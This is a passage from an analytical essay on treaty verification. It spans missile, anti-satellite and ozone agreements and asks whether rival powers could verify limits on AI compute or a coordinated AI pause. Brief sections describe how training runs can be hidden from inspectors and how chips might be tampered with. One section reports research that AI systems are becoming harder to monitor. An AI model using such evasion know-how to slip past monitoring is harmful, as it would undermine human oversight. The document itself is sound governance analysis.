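In space, by contrast, verification became harder over time. Early satellites did few things, and American officials believed they could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons without verification provisions. Satellites later took on dozens of military and commercial jobs, and spacecraft became able to dock with one another, which meant that a craft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle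 on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not show that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify and that the inspections needed could expose sensitive information.

This comparison is strong because the missile agreements and the anti-satellite talks overlapped in time. The superpowers signed SALT II, their second missile agreement, in June 1979 while the first anti-satellite talks were stalling, and the INF Treaty in 1987 as the last round of anti-satellite talks was getting under way. The rivalry was the same in both cases, and the main difference was what each side could check.

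The missile half of the comparison is less clear than the satellite half. Coe and Vaynman credit SALT I to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the divergence of the rockets, which they say happened independently of any improvement in satellites. Both changes made cheating easier to detect, so the disagreement hardly affects the claim about verifiability. A more serious problem for that claim is that a freeze in 1964 would have preserved an American lead. By the 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, which gave the Soviet Union a better reason to sign.

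### Moving the limit to something others can check

Negotiators can often change what a rule covers so that rivals can check it. SALT I counted silos and submarine launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles inside them. A ban on producing the uranium and plutonium for bombs is easier to monitor than a ban on turning that material into bombs, because production takes place slowly at a few large plants, while a state can assemble weapons quickly at many military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied the same reasoning. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A limit of a hundred warheads also needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters much less when the other side already expects a hundred.

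Inspections can also be restricted by place, by time or by what inspectors report. The Korean armistice limited inspectors to named ports of entry, and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel limited them to certain zones. The INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period. A neutral body can do the checking and report only whether a state is complying, provided that both sides trust it not to leak. That trust became harder to establish after spies penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

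These adjustments have drawbacks. The test ban covered only tests that could be monitored, so the superpowers could go on testing underground. Between the wars, the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, but that would have been ruinous for everyone else. Anyone judging a proposed rule should look at what the checkable version leaves out, because negotiators may have made it verifiable by dropping the part that mattered.

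### Cheating without a military rival

No military balance was at stake in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. It required countries to phase out CFC-11, a refrigerant that DuPont and its competitors once made. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen when they should have been falling. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) cites 2019 research by Rigby and colleagues as evidence that China had increased production and consumption of CFC-11 in violation of its commitments. The likely motive was profit rather than military advantage.

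The claim that verifiability matters mainly under rivalry fits this case poorly. The illegal producers could be called commercial rivals of everyone who obeyed the rule, but if any profit from cheating counts as rivalry, no case could refute the claim. It is more useful to say that verifiability matters when someone gains by cheating, and that military rivalry is a common source of very large gains. The cheater may also be someone other than the government that signed, since a government may sincerely support a rule that factories within its borders would profit from breaking.

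The formula suggests why a modest profit could be enough to motivate cheating. The treaty's procedures mostly help countries that fall short, and a country loses its rights only in extreme cases, so a cheater has little to lose. This matches the example where S was 0.34 and even a small G required detection.

If small penalties are the problem, linking the treaty to trade should help, and Lundberg and colleagues tested this. They found that after signing regional trade agreements, countries used more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their targets, though mostly still within their limits. Agreements that included provisions on these chemicals offset the increase. But the provisions worked equally well whether or not a trade partner could enforce them through dispute settlement. If fear of penalties made countries comply, the enforceable provisions should have worked better. The results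 cover countries' reported consumption, so they may miss secret production like that in the CFC-11 case.

### When a verifiable treaty lapses

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, it was technically among the most verifiable treaties ever made, with data exchanges, notifications and eighteen inspection visits a year. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

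Both sides said that they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits anyway. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) reports no evidence of large-scale breaches, although without inspectors smaller ones would probably have gone unnoticed. The limits thus survived for three years on satellites and mutual interest. The war had made one party unwilling to allow inspections, even though the technology was no harder to inspect than before. Rivalry can therefore make verification harder as well as more necessary.

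In September 2025 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered to observe New START's limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the offer did not include verification. The United States never formally replied. It objected that the treaty did not bind China and did not cover tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, according to a report carried by KSAT, *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026).

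Better inspections would not have resolved either objection, because both were about what the treaty limited and which countries it bound. Verification may still have played a part. President Trump called the treaty "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and with inspections suspended it was harder to prove him wrong. But the administration's arms control officials said that extending the treaty would not have served American interests even if an extension had been legally possible.

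The interwar naval treaties ended in a similar way. Cheating on large ships was still easy to spot, but new governments in Germany and Japan no longer wanted the limits. Treaties have also survived proven cheating. Egel and Vaynman describe Soviet violations of both SALT II and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, including a banned radar. Neither agreement collapsed, and the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the complaints were unresolved. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection ends the deal automatically, but real governments weigh what they would lose by ending it.

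A proposed rule can be tested by asking whether each party would still want it if it knew that all the others were complying. If they all would but still cannot agree, verification is probably the obstacle, as it was for anti-satellite weapons. If any party would not, as was the case for the American government with New START, better verification will not save the rule.

By that test, a three-way nuclear treaty faces problems that come before inspection. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building warheads, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own, which he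 called "a hard thing for me to do".

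## Whether limits on AI could be verified between rival powers

The superpowers never banned anti-satellite weapons because they could not tell a weapon from an ordinary spacecraft and would not let each other inspect one. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail for the same two reasons. An AI system that picks targets may run on the same chips as one that sorts parcels, and inspectors would need access to the inner workings of each system's software to tell them apart. Armed forces and businesses are also likely to build AI into many other things, so that access would expose weapons and products that the treaty does not cover. States would refuse such access even if both sides stood to gain from a limit.

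### How far the forecast goes beyond its cases

Vaynman and Volpe left out components, support systems, and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as propulsion and stealth. They describe AI as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities", so their rule would exclude most of it. The forecast is therefore an extrapolation.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the exclusion made their theory harder to confirm. Most of the excluded technologies would have counted as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and no international agreement limits them, so including them would have made the pattern look stronger. But they also explain that states have little to gain from jointly limiting propulsion or microprocessors, and so little reason to try, which makes the lack of agreements weak evidence for the theory. Rivals might gain a great deal from limiting frontier AI, and the study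 provides no evidence of what happens when rivals badly want to limit an enabling technology.

Cyber weapons are probably the nearest case in the set. They are also software, and no arms treaty limits them. But a state can write a cyber weapon in secret on ordinary computers, whereas training a frontier AI system takes large numbers of specialised chips. The main reply to the forecast depends on this difference.

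### What counting chips can show

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for building AI rules around compute. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computation comes in units that inspectors can count. Production is also concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories able to make the more advanced types of chips in 2023. Negotiators could therefore limit compute, much as SALT I limited missile silos because satellites could see them.

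Counting a country's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what it is using them for. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. So a limit on the number of chips is much easier to verify than a rule about their use.

### Which agreements rivals could verify

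*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the same group by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates possible AI agreements by how well states could verify them. It rates each kind twice, once assuming states adopt it immediately and once assuming they first spend five years preparing seriously.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
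| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The row on weapons is consistent with Vaynman and Volpe's forecast, which is about military uses of AI. The disagreement is over data centres, where most proposals for limiting frontier AI would apply. If two governments adopted the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed for American companies, it would belong in the data centre row, because each government would have to know which AI system was doing the other's research.

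To make the ratings robust, Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy. They assumed that developers could spread large training runs across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would rapidly increase what a given amount of compute could do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that. The five-year estimate is more optimistic, since it depends on governments paying for the work and letting inspectors in.

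Their scheme for data centres tries to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Suppose China had to show the United States that it had kept to a limit on training. It would work roughly like this:

1. Both countries inspect the hardware in China's declared data centres and then monitor it continuously.
2. As the machines run, they produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it.
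3. China sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Software there checks the data against the commitments and runs tests that the United States wrote and China cannot see.
5. Only the result comes out.

If it worked perfectly, the scheme would remove the trade-off between transparency and security, because each side would learn only whether the other had complied. But a spy who broke into the neutral data centre would find both countries' secrets in one place. The scheme also covers only declared data centres, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden ones.

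There are two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing Nvidia chips that keeps data private even from the machine's owner. The other puts new devices in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip could take as little as several months to design, build and install, but they concede that nobody knows how difficult or expensive they would be to use at scale. Adding new features to the chips would take years. A rival would also find those features hard to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A simpler device, made with older technology in a factory that both sides can watch, avoids that problem.

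States can also make inspections less dangerous before any treaty exists. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors who come to look at chips see nothing else. The integration that worries Vaynman and Volpe therefore depends partly on where governments choose to put their data centres and military equipment.

### What the hardware can already do

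Ansari rated 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on compute, on a scale from ready to use to speculative. Inspectors can already visit data centres, measure their electricity use and search trade records for smuggled chips. Other methods need engineering but no new science. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

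The methods that would show what the chips are doing are the least mature. They include tamper-resistant counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a system, and switches that disable a chip whose licence has expired. Ansari concludes that treaties most need these methods, which is true of a treaty with detailed rules about training. But a simple cap on chips could rely mostly on inspections, power monitoring and a register of chips, which Ansari also rates as good fits for a treaty.

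Ansari is more cautious than Harack and colleagues about confidential computing. In April 2026 Ansari reported that existing versions did not cover work spread across many chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. They were also not designed to resist physical attacks by the chip's owner, which under a treaty would be the state being inspected. Ansari thinks a state could physically alter a few chips but not thousands, and that a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is a greater danger. The realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections.

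The timetable for new chips is tight. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the counters, plus four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. But governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to end between about 2032 and 2036.

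Training is also getting easier to hide. Startups have trained systems with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. A developer can split one large run into many small ones, each below a reporting limit. It can also train a large system in secret and use that system's answers to teach a smaller one that complies with the rules (distillation). A cap on a country's total chips is harder to evade by splitting runs than a limit on each run, provided inspectors can find small data centres as well as large ones.

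### A pause that gets harder to check

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long two countries could maintain a pause on developing more capable AI if each could catch the other cheating some of the time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a way to test plans like the AI Futures Project's, under which the United States and China would pause frontier AI in 2035 and restart in 2040.

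In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. If the follower secretly keeps working during a pause, its gains from the leader's ideas shrink as the gap does, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

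The time available shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The visible gap between the countries would be the same on each date.

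Whether the pause holds also depends on what each government would gain by cheating. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future an additional 4, which the two countries split equally unless one pulls ahead. Gan assumes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

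| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A cheater who is caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If monitors make m findings a month on average and have w months to make one, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−mw). That reaches 32% when

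m = 0.383 / w

With 12 months to work in, the monitors need 0.032 findings a month.

Each country will pay for monitoring only if it costs no more than the pause is worth. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and Gan sets each country's cost of monitoring at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate monitors need at least 0.383/0.056 = 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

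Gan then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change from the main example | Catch-up time needed | Pause supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Each government needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |

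Shared safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat. But inspectors would have to check the research too, and the benefit disappears if that raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation stops at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause Gan assumes, because after that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, even the 12 months available on the first day are too few.

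The results also depend on compute continuing to grow. If it doubled every three months, the pause would be supportable only until month 10.9. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would therefore stop the catch-up time from shrinking. Inspectors can count chips better than anything else, so this may be the most useful addition to a pause. It would also be among the most expensive, since companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres would have to stop expanding their ordinary business too.

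### Why closely matched rivals need more monitoring

A follower that relies on the leader's ideas slows down as it gets closer, while one that relies on its own research speeds up as its compute grows. Gan kept the follower six months behind the leader and varied how much of its initial progress came from the leader.

| Share of progress from the leader's ideas | Catch-up time at the start | Pause supportable until |
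|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | Never |
| None, with the same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never |

Under the formula for m, closer rivals need more monitoring because a finding is useful only if it comes before the cheater catches up. With equal compute, the monitors have 4.4 months instead of 12, so they need about 2.7 times as many findings a month (12/4.4). Neither country would pay for that at the original cost. At half the cost the pause could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

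If the rivals are also equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and monitoring cannot stop it in time. A pause could then work only if a small lead gave little advantage. The pause could hold until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it could never start if six months were enough.

So it matters a great deal how much of China's progress in AI comes from American ideas. In Gan's main example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which seems low for China. Quick Chinese imitations of American systems don't settle the question, because either a skilled copier or a strong independent researcher would produce them.

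*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises competition modelling that also found closely matched rivals to be particularly dangerous. Yet rivals often refuse to negotiate until they are closely matched. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. Hatz describes a similar explanation for why the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for nuclear control in the 1940s, which Moscow saw as a way to preserve American dominance. China may therefore be most willing to sign an AI treaty when the treaty is hardest to verify.

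The same problem appears on a smaller scale in Gan's figures. Restricting the follower's access to chips or ideas gives the leader more time. For example, halving the rate at which ideas spread raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But a follower that expects less from a race also expects less from a pause that preserves everyone's position, so it has more reason to cheat. If the leader expects 55% of the control instead of 50%, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Export controls could both lengthen the catch-up time and give the follower more reason to cheat, but Gan does not calculate the combined effect.

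### What Gan's dates leave out

Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and has no evidence for the values of survival and control. The dates are useful for comparing assumptions, but month 18.9 is not a forecast.

Gan also counts the resources spent on monitoring but omits the security risk, which is the main reason Coe and Vaynman give for why arms control is rare. This omission makes a pause look easier to reach. In the main example, the pause can't start if the cost of monitoring rises by more than about 74%, from 27 to 47. If the secrets a government feared losing were worth three-quarters as much to it as the inspectors and equipment, and the danger grew with the amount of monitoring, there would be no agreement. Because both governments have to consent, the one with more to hide would determine whether they reached an agreement.

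A 32% chance of catching a cheater is also less than most governments would accept. It deters a government that reasons as Gan assumes, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To keep a cheater's chance of success below 10%, monitors would need to make 0.19 findings a month. Each country would then lose 5.2 from the monitoring, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. Gan also assumes that findings are always true and that both sides accept them. American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of hidden weapons, which suggests that real findings will be less clear.

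Overtaking the leader also might not be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts with more compute and is still first to reach AI that outperforms human experts in every field. The follower's breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

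The dates also change with the assumed risk of catastrophe. When Gan used the risks from the simulations, 80% in a race and 2.3% with a full pause, the threat to restart was not believable at first. A government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster, and the rival would know it. The threat became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause could be sustained from then until month 10.4. With a much lower risk of 28% in a race, the threat was believable from the beginning, but the pause was worth too little for governments to keep paying for the monitoring, and it lasted only until month 0.1.

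### Checking what AI systems do

All of this concerns how much AI development a country does, but many proposed rules cover what the resulting systems can do or how they behave, such as a ban on systems that carry out cyberattacks or a cap on capability. Two countries with the same number of chips could produce very different systems, so inspectors would have to test the systems to verify these rules.

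The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is doing what they intended. Developers commonly have one AI system watch another by reviewing the steps it takes and the reasoning it writes down, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

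The institute's testers have the developers' cooperation. Inspectors from a rival state would have less access and more reason to suspect a trick, so a treaty about the behaviour of AI systems would be harder to verify than these findings suggest. The trend doesn't affect chip counts, but a limit on compute restrains dangerous behaviour only indirectly, and the link is getting weaker. Ansari cites research showing that adapting an existing system to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its original training, far too little for chip inspectors to notice.

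Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding these problems by limiting what states do with AI rather than what they build. Two governments might agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, for example. Neither would need to inspect anything, since the effects of an attack would be visible. But a government could respond only after the damage was done. It might also not know whom to respond to, because attackers can hide the source of a cyberattack and, as Harack and colleagues note, states often cannot discover who was responsible.

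## How to judge whether agreement needs a cheap substitute

A rule that rivals can check may still fail because obeying it costs too much. A substitute lowers the cost. Patent records suggest that chemists did most of the work on replacements for CFCs after governments had signed the 1987 ozone treaty, contrary to a common account that the treaty succeeded because replacements were ready.

### Why expensive treaties fall apart

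The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that governments make environmental treaties only when cooperation costs them little compared with what they gain. Suppose a hundred countries use a harmful chemical, and each country that gives it up pays a cost of 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. If all of them give it up, each is 95 better off (100 − 5). But a country that goes back to the chemical while the other 99 stay off it saves 5 and loses only 1. Every country has the same incentive, so at best a handful stay off the chemical.

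Ignoring how others might react, a country gives up the chemical if

c ≤ pB + t

Here c is the cost of giving up the chemical, B is what the country gains from its own cut if the harm is real, and p is how likely its government thinks the harm is. The last term, t, is what the country would lose by staying outside the treaty, such as trade. In the example, p is 1, B is 1 and t is 0, so the treaty holds only if c falls to 1 or less. At that cost each country would give up the chemical anyway, so the treaty would add little.

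Consensus on harm raises p, and a substitute lowers c. If c is greater than B + t, even complete consensus is not enough. This is the third claim about interactions in mathematical form, except that a large enough penalty for staying out can make up for an expensive substitute. If t were 4, the treaty in the example would hold at the original cost of 5.

A penalty works only if governments believe it will be imposed. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of American tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

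### Sunstein's figures for ozone and climate

In a 2007 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. His ozone figures come from the EPA and count mostly the skin cancer deaths the treaty would prevent over more than a century. His climate figures come from economic modelling.

| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
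|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, the ozone treaty's benefits to the United States were 170 times its costs, and cutting CFCs without other countries would still have brought benefits 65 times the costs. Kyoto's costs to the United States would have been 27 times its benefits. Sunstein concludes that the United States followed its own interest both times. He adds that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives to CFCs, so the treaty suited them too.

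The figures support Barrett's argument, but they are limited evidence about the role of substitutes. If cutting CFCs had cost ten times as much, $210 billion, the benefits of acting alone would still have been more than six times the cost. The ozone treaty looked like a bargain mainly because the harm from CFCs was so large. The EPA was also pressing for limits on CFCs at the time, so it may have overestimated the benefits.

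### What replacing CFCs would cost

Producers expected the new chemicals to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. What a buyer notices is the effect on the price of the finished product, which is

price increase = s × (m − 1)

where s is the chemical's share of the product's price and m is how many times more the replacement costs. If a $600 refrigerator contains $3 worth of CFCs (invented figures), s is 0.5%, and a replacement at ten times the price adds 4.5%, or $27. If the chemical made up a fifth of the price, the same replacement would add 180%. A substitute can therefore be very expensive by the kilogram and still be cheap enough for a treaty.

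Refrigerator and air conditioner makers worried more about timing. They wanted to bring in the new chemicals with new models, so that nobody would have to scrap working equipment.

Nobody had a finished replacement for these uses. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too costly. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, writes that no substitute was readily apparent when the negotiations began and that any was likely to be expensive. Governments did have a forecast, because by the time of the treaty the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. Maxwell and Briscoe think this concession greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. The EPA then wanted CFCs gone within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years.

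Factories could make some cuts without new chemicals, by using CFCs more efficiently or recycling them. In 1988 American regulators approved HCFC-22, which destroys about a twentieth as much ozone per kilogram as the main CFCs, for fast-food packaging. The first cuts were therefore cheap, but the cost rose steeply after that.

### What the treaty required

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs. A country outside the treaty could therefore expect to lose customers.

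The treaty also made its targets easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority of members could speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change bound every member six months after formal notice, even those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical took a formal amendment, which applied only to countries that ratified it. Meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 used these two procedures to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 1996 and to add more chemicals to the list. A fund paid poorer countries to switch.

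World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. DeSombre adds that the change cost industry far less than many had predicted. The change also created a black market. This smuggling and the later CFC-11 cheating in China show that some buyers and producers still found CFCs attractive long after substitutes were on sale.

### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

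*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) is the first quantitative study of whether the replacements for CFCs came before or after the treaty. It covers 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had named as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year, and did the same for a control group of chemicals with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

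Before 1987 few patents or articles mentioned the 14 molecules, and the trend was flat. After the signing, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, relative to the control group. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a delay that roughly matches the time it takes to turn research into a patent application or a published article. Dugoua's estimates are the same in the 2021 working paper and in the June 2023 version, finished three days before the journal accepted the study.

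Dugoua also used synthetic control, which builds a weighted blend of the control chemicals to match each replacement's history before 1987, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. This gave increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. If there would have been 20 patents in a year without the treaty, the estimate with the treaty is 100 by the first method and 47 by synthetic control.

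The lower estimate, a 135% rise in patents, is probably safer than the 400% one. A 1983 study estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. At those prices, a 135% rise means 0.14% to 0.27% more patents for every 1% rise in price, which is within the 0.06% to 0.35% range that earlier research found for energy prices. A 400% rise means 0.4% to 0.8%, which is above that range, though a study of clean cars and fuel prices found an even larger effect.

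Patents on the replacements climbed gradually, which suggests that firms had not invented them earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. If they had, patents should have jumped in 1987 and then levelled off, because each firm would have hurried to file before its competitors. Patents also rose about as much for replacements that never went into consumer appliances, which suggests that pressure from consumers frightened by the ozone hole did not drive the research.

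Other explanations are harder to rule out. Scientists established in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica, a year before the rise in patents became significant. American producers also expected strict rules at home with or without a treaty. The study is good evidence that the burst of research came after 1987, and somewhat weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it. Either way, Sunstein's claim that manufacturers had already started the transition applies at most to the easy uses.

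The flat trend suggests that the American restrictions of the 1970s did little to start the search for substitutes, although DeSombre credits them with starting it. A rule gives firms little reason to invent better products when existing ones can satisfy it. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays from 1978, but firms could comply without research because pump sprays and other cheap alternatives already existed.

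### How a modest target can lead to a strict one

Dugoua infers a sequence from this history. Governments agreed on a target that industry thought it could meet with some research. The trade restrictions made the target believable, so firms expected the cost of using CFCs to keep rising and started working on replacements. This research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and governments then accepted targets that would have been out of reach in 1987.

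In the formula's terms, suppose each government will pay up to 3 for each half of the cut. The first half costs 2 and the second costs 8, so in the first round they agree only to the first half. That agreement prompts research that lowers the cost of the second half to 2.5, and in the next round they agree to that as well. If they had insisted on a complete ban at the start, they would have had to pay 10 for something worth 6, and there would have been no treaty.

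This changes what Barrett's theory implies. A treaty that asks for little more than governments would have done alone may still matter a great deal because of what it makes possible later. But the stricter targets of 1990 and 1992 also followed firmer scientific evidence, which raised p while cheaper substitutes lowered c. We cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

The designers of the Kyoto Protocol hoped for a similar sequence. Industrialised countries would cut emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12 and accept lower limits in later agreements. The rising price of emissions would then push firms towards renewable energy, nuclear power or carbon capture. The plan failed at the first step. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target and its government had given up on meeting it. China and India joined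 because the treaty required no cuts from them, and Russia joined with more permits than it needed.

Unlike the ozone treaty, Kyoto required first cuts that were expensive for many countries, and it carried almost no penalty for leaving or cheating. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would have fixed the lack of penalties, because strong restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were a few chemicals with limited uses, while nearly every product takes energy to make, and identical products from the same country can involve very different emissions. Barrett recommends separate agreements for each gas and industry, each with the enforcement that suits it.

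### Consensus with and without a substitute

The history of CFCs and carbon dioxide covers all four combinations of the two conditions, at least roughly.

| | Cheap replacement available or expected soon | No cheap replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad agreement on the harm** | CFCs, 1990–92: complete phase-out | Carbon dioxide, 1990s: nearly every country joined a convention that required no cuts |
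| **Agreement weak or disputed** | Aerosol sprays, 1970s: the United States banned CFCs in most of them, but European governments refused | Other uses of CFCs, 1980: the EPA proposed limits and then dropped them |

The only lasting international phase-out is in the top left cell, as the third claim predicts. In the aerosol case, a cheap replacement was not enough by itself. European companies could have switched to the same pump sprays as American ones, but they faced less pressure to do so.

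The top left cell is less certain than it looks, because the 1987 treaty came while scientists were still arguing about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process caused the ozone hole. DeSombre calls the Montreal Protocol the first global environmental treaty to address a problem that was still only theoretical. Governments accepted a modest cut on incomplete evidence partly because industry had said that substitutes were possible. This fits the suspicion that the two conditions help create each other, and it means the table can't cleanly separate their effects.

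### Where the ozone treaty lacked a substitute

The treaty's exemptions allow a closer comparison, since the institutions and most of the members are the same. Members could request exemptions for "essential" uses of CFCs. In 1992 they set up a process to judge the requests, and they turned down a number of them. The best-known exemption covered asthma inhalers, where a replacement took years to test.

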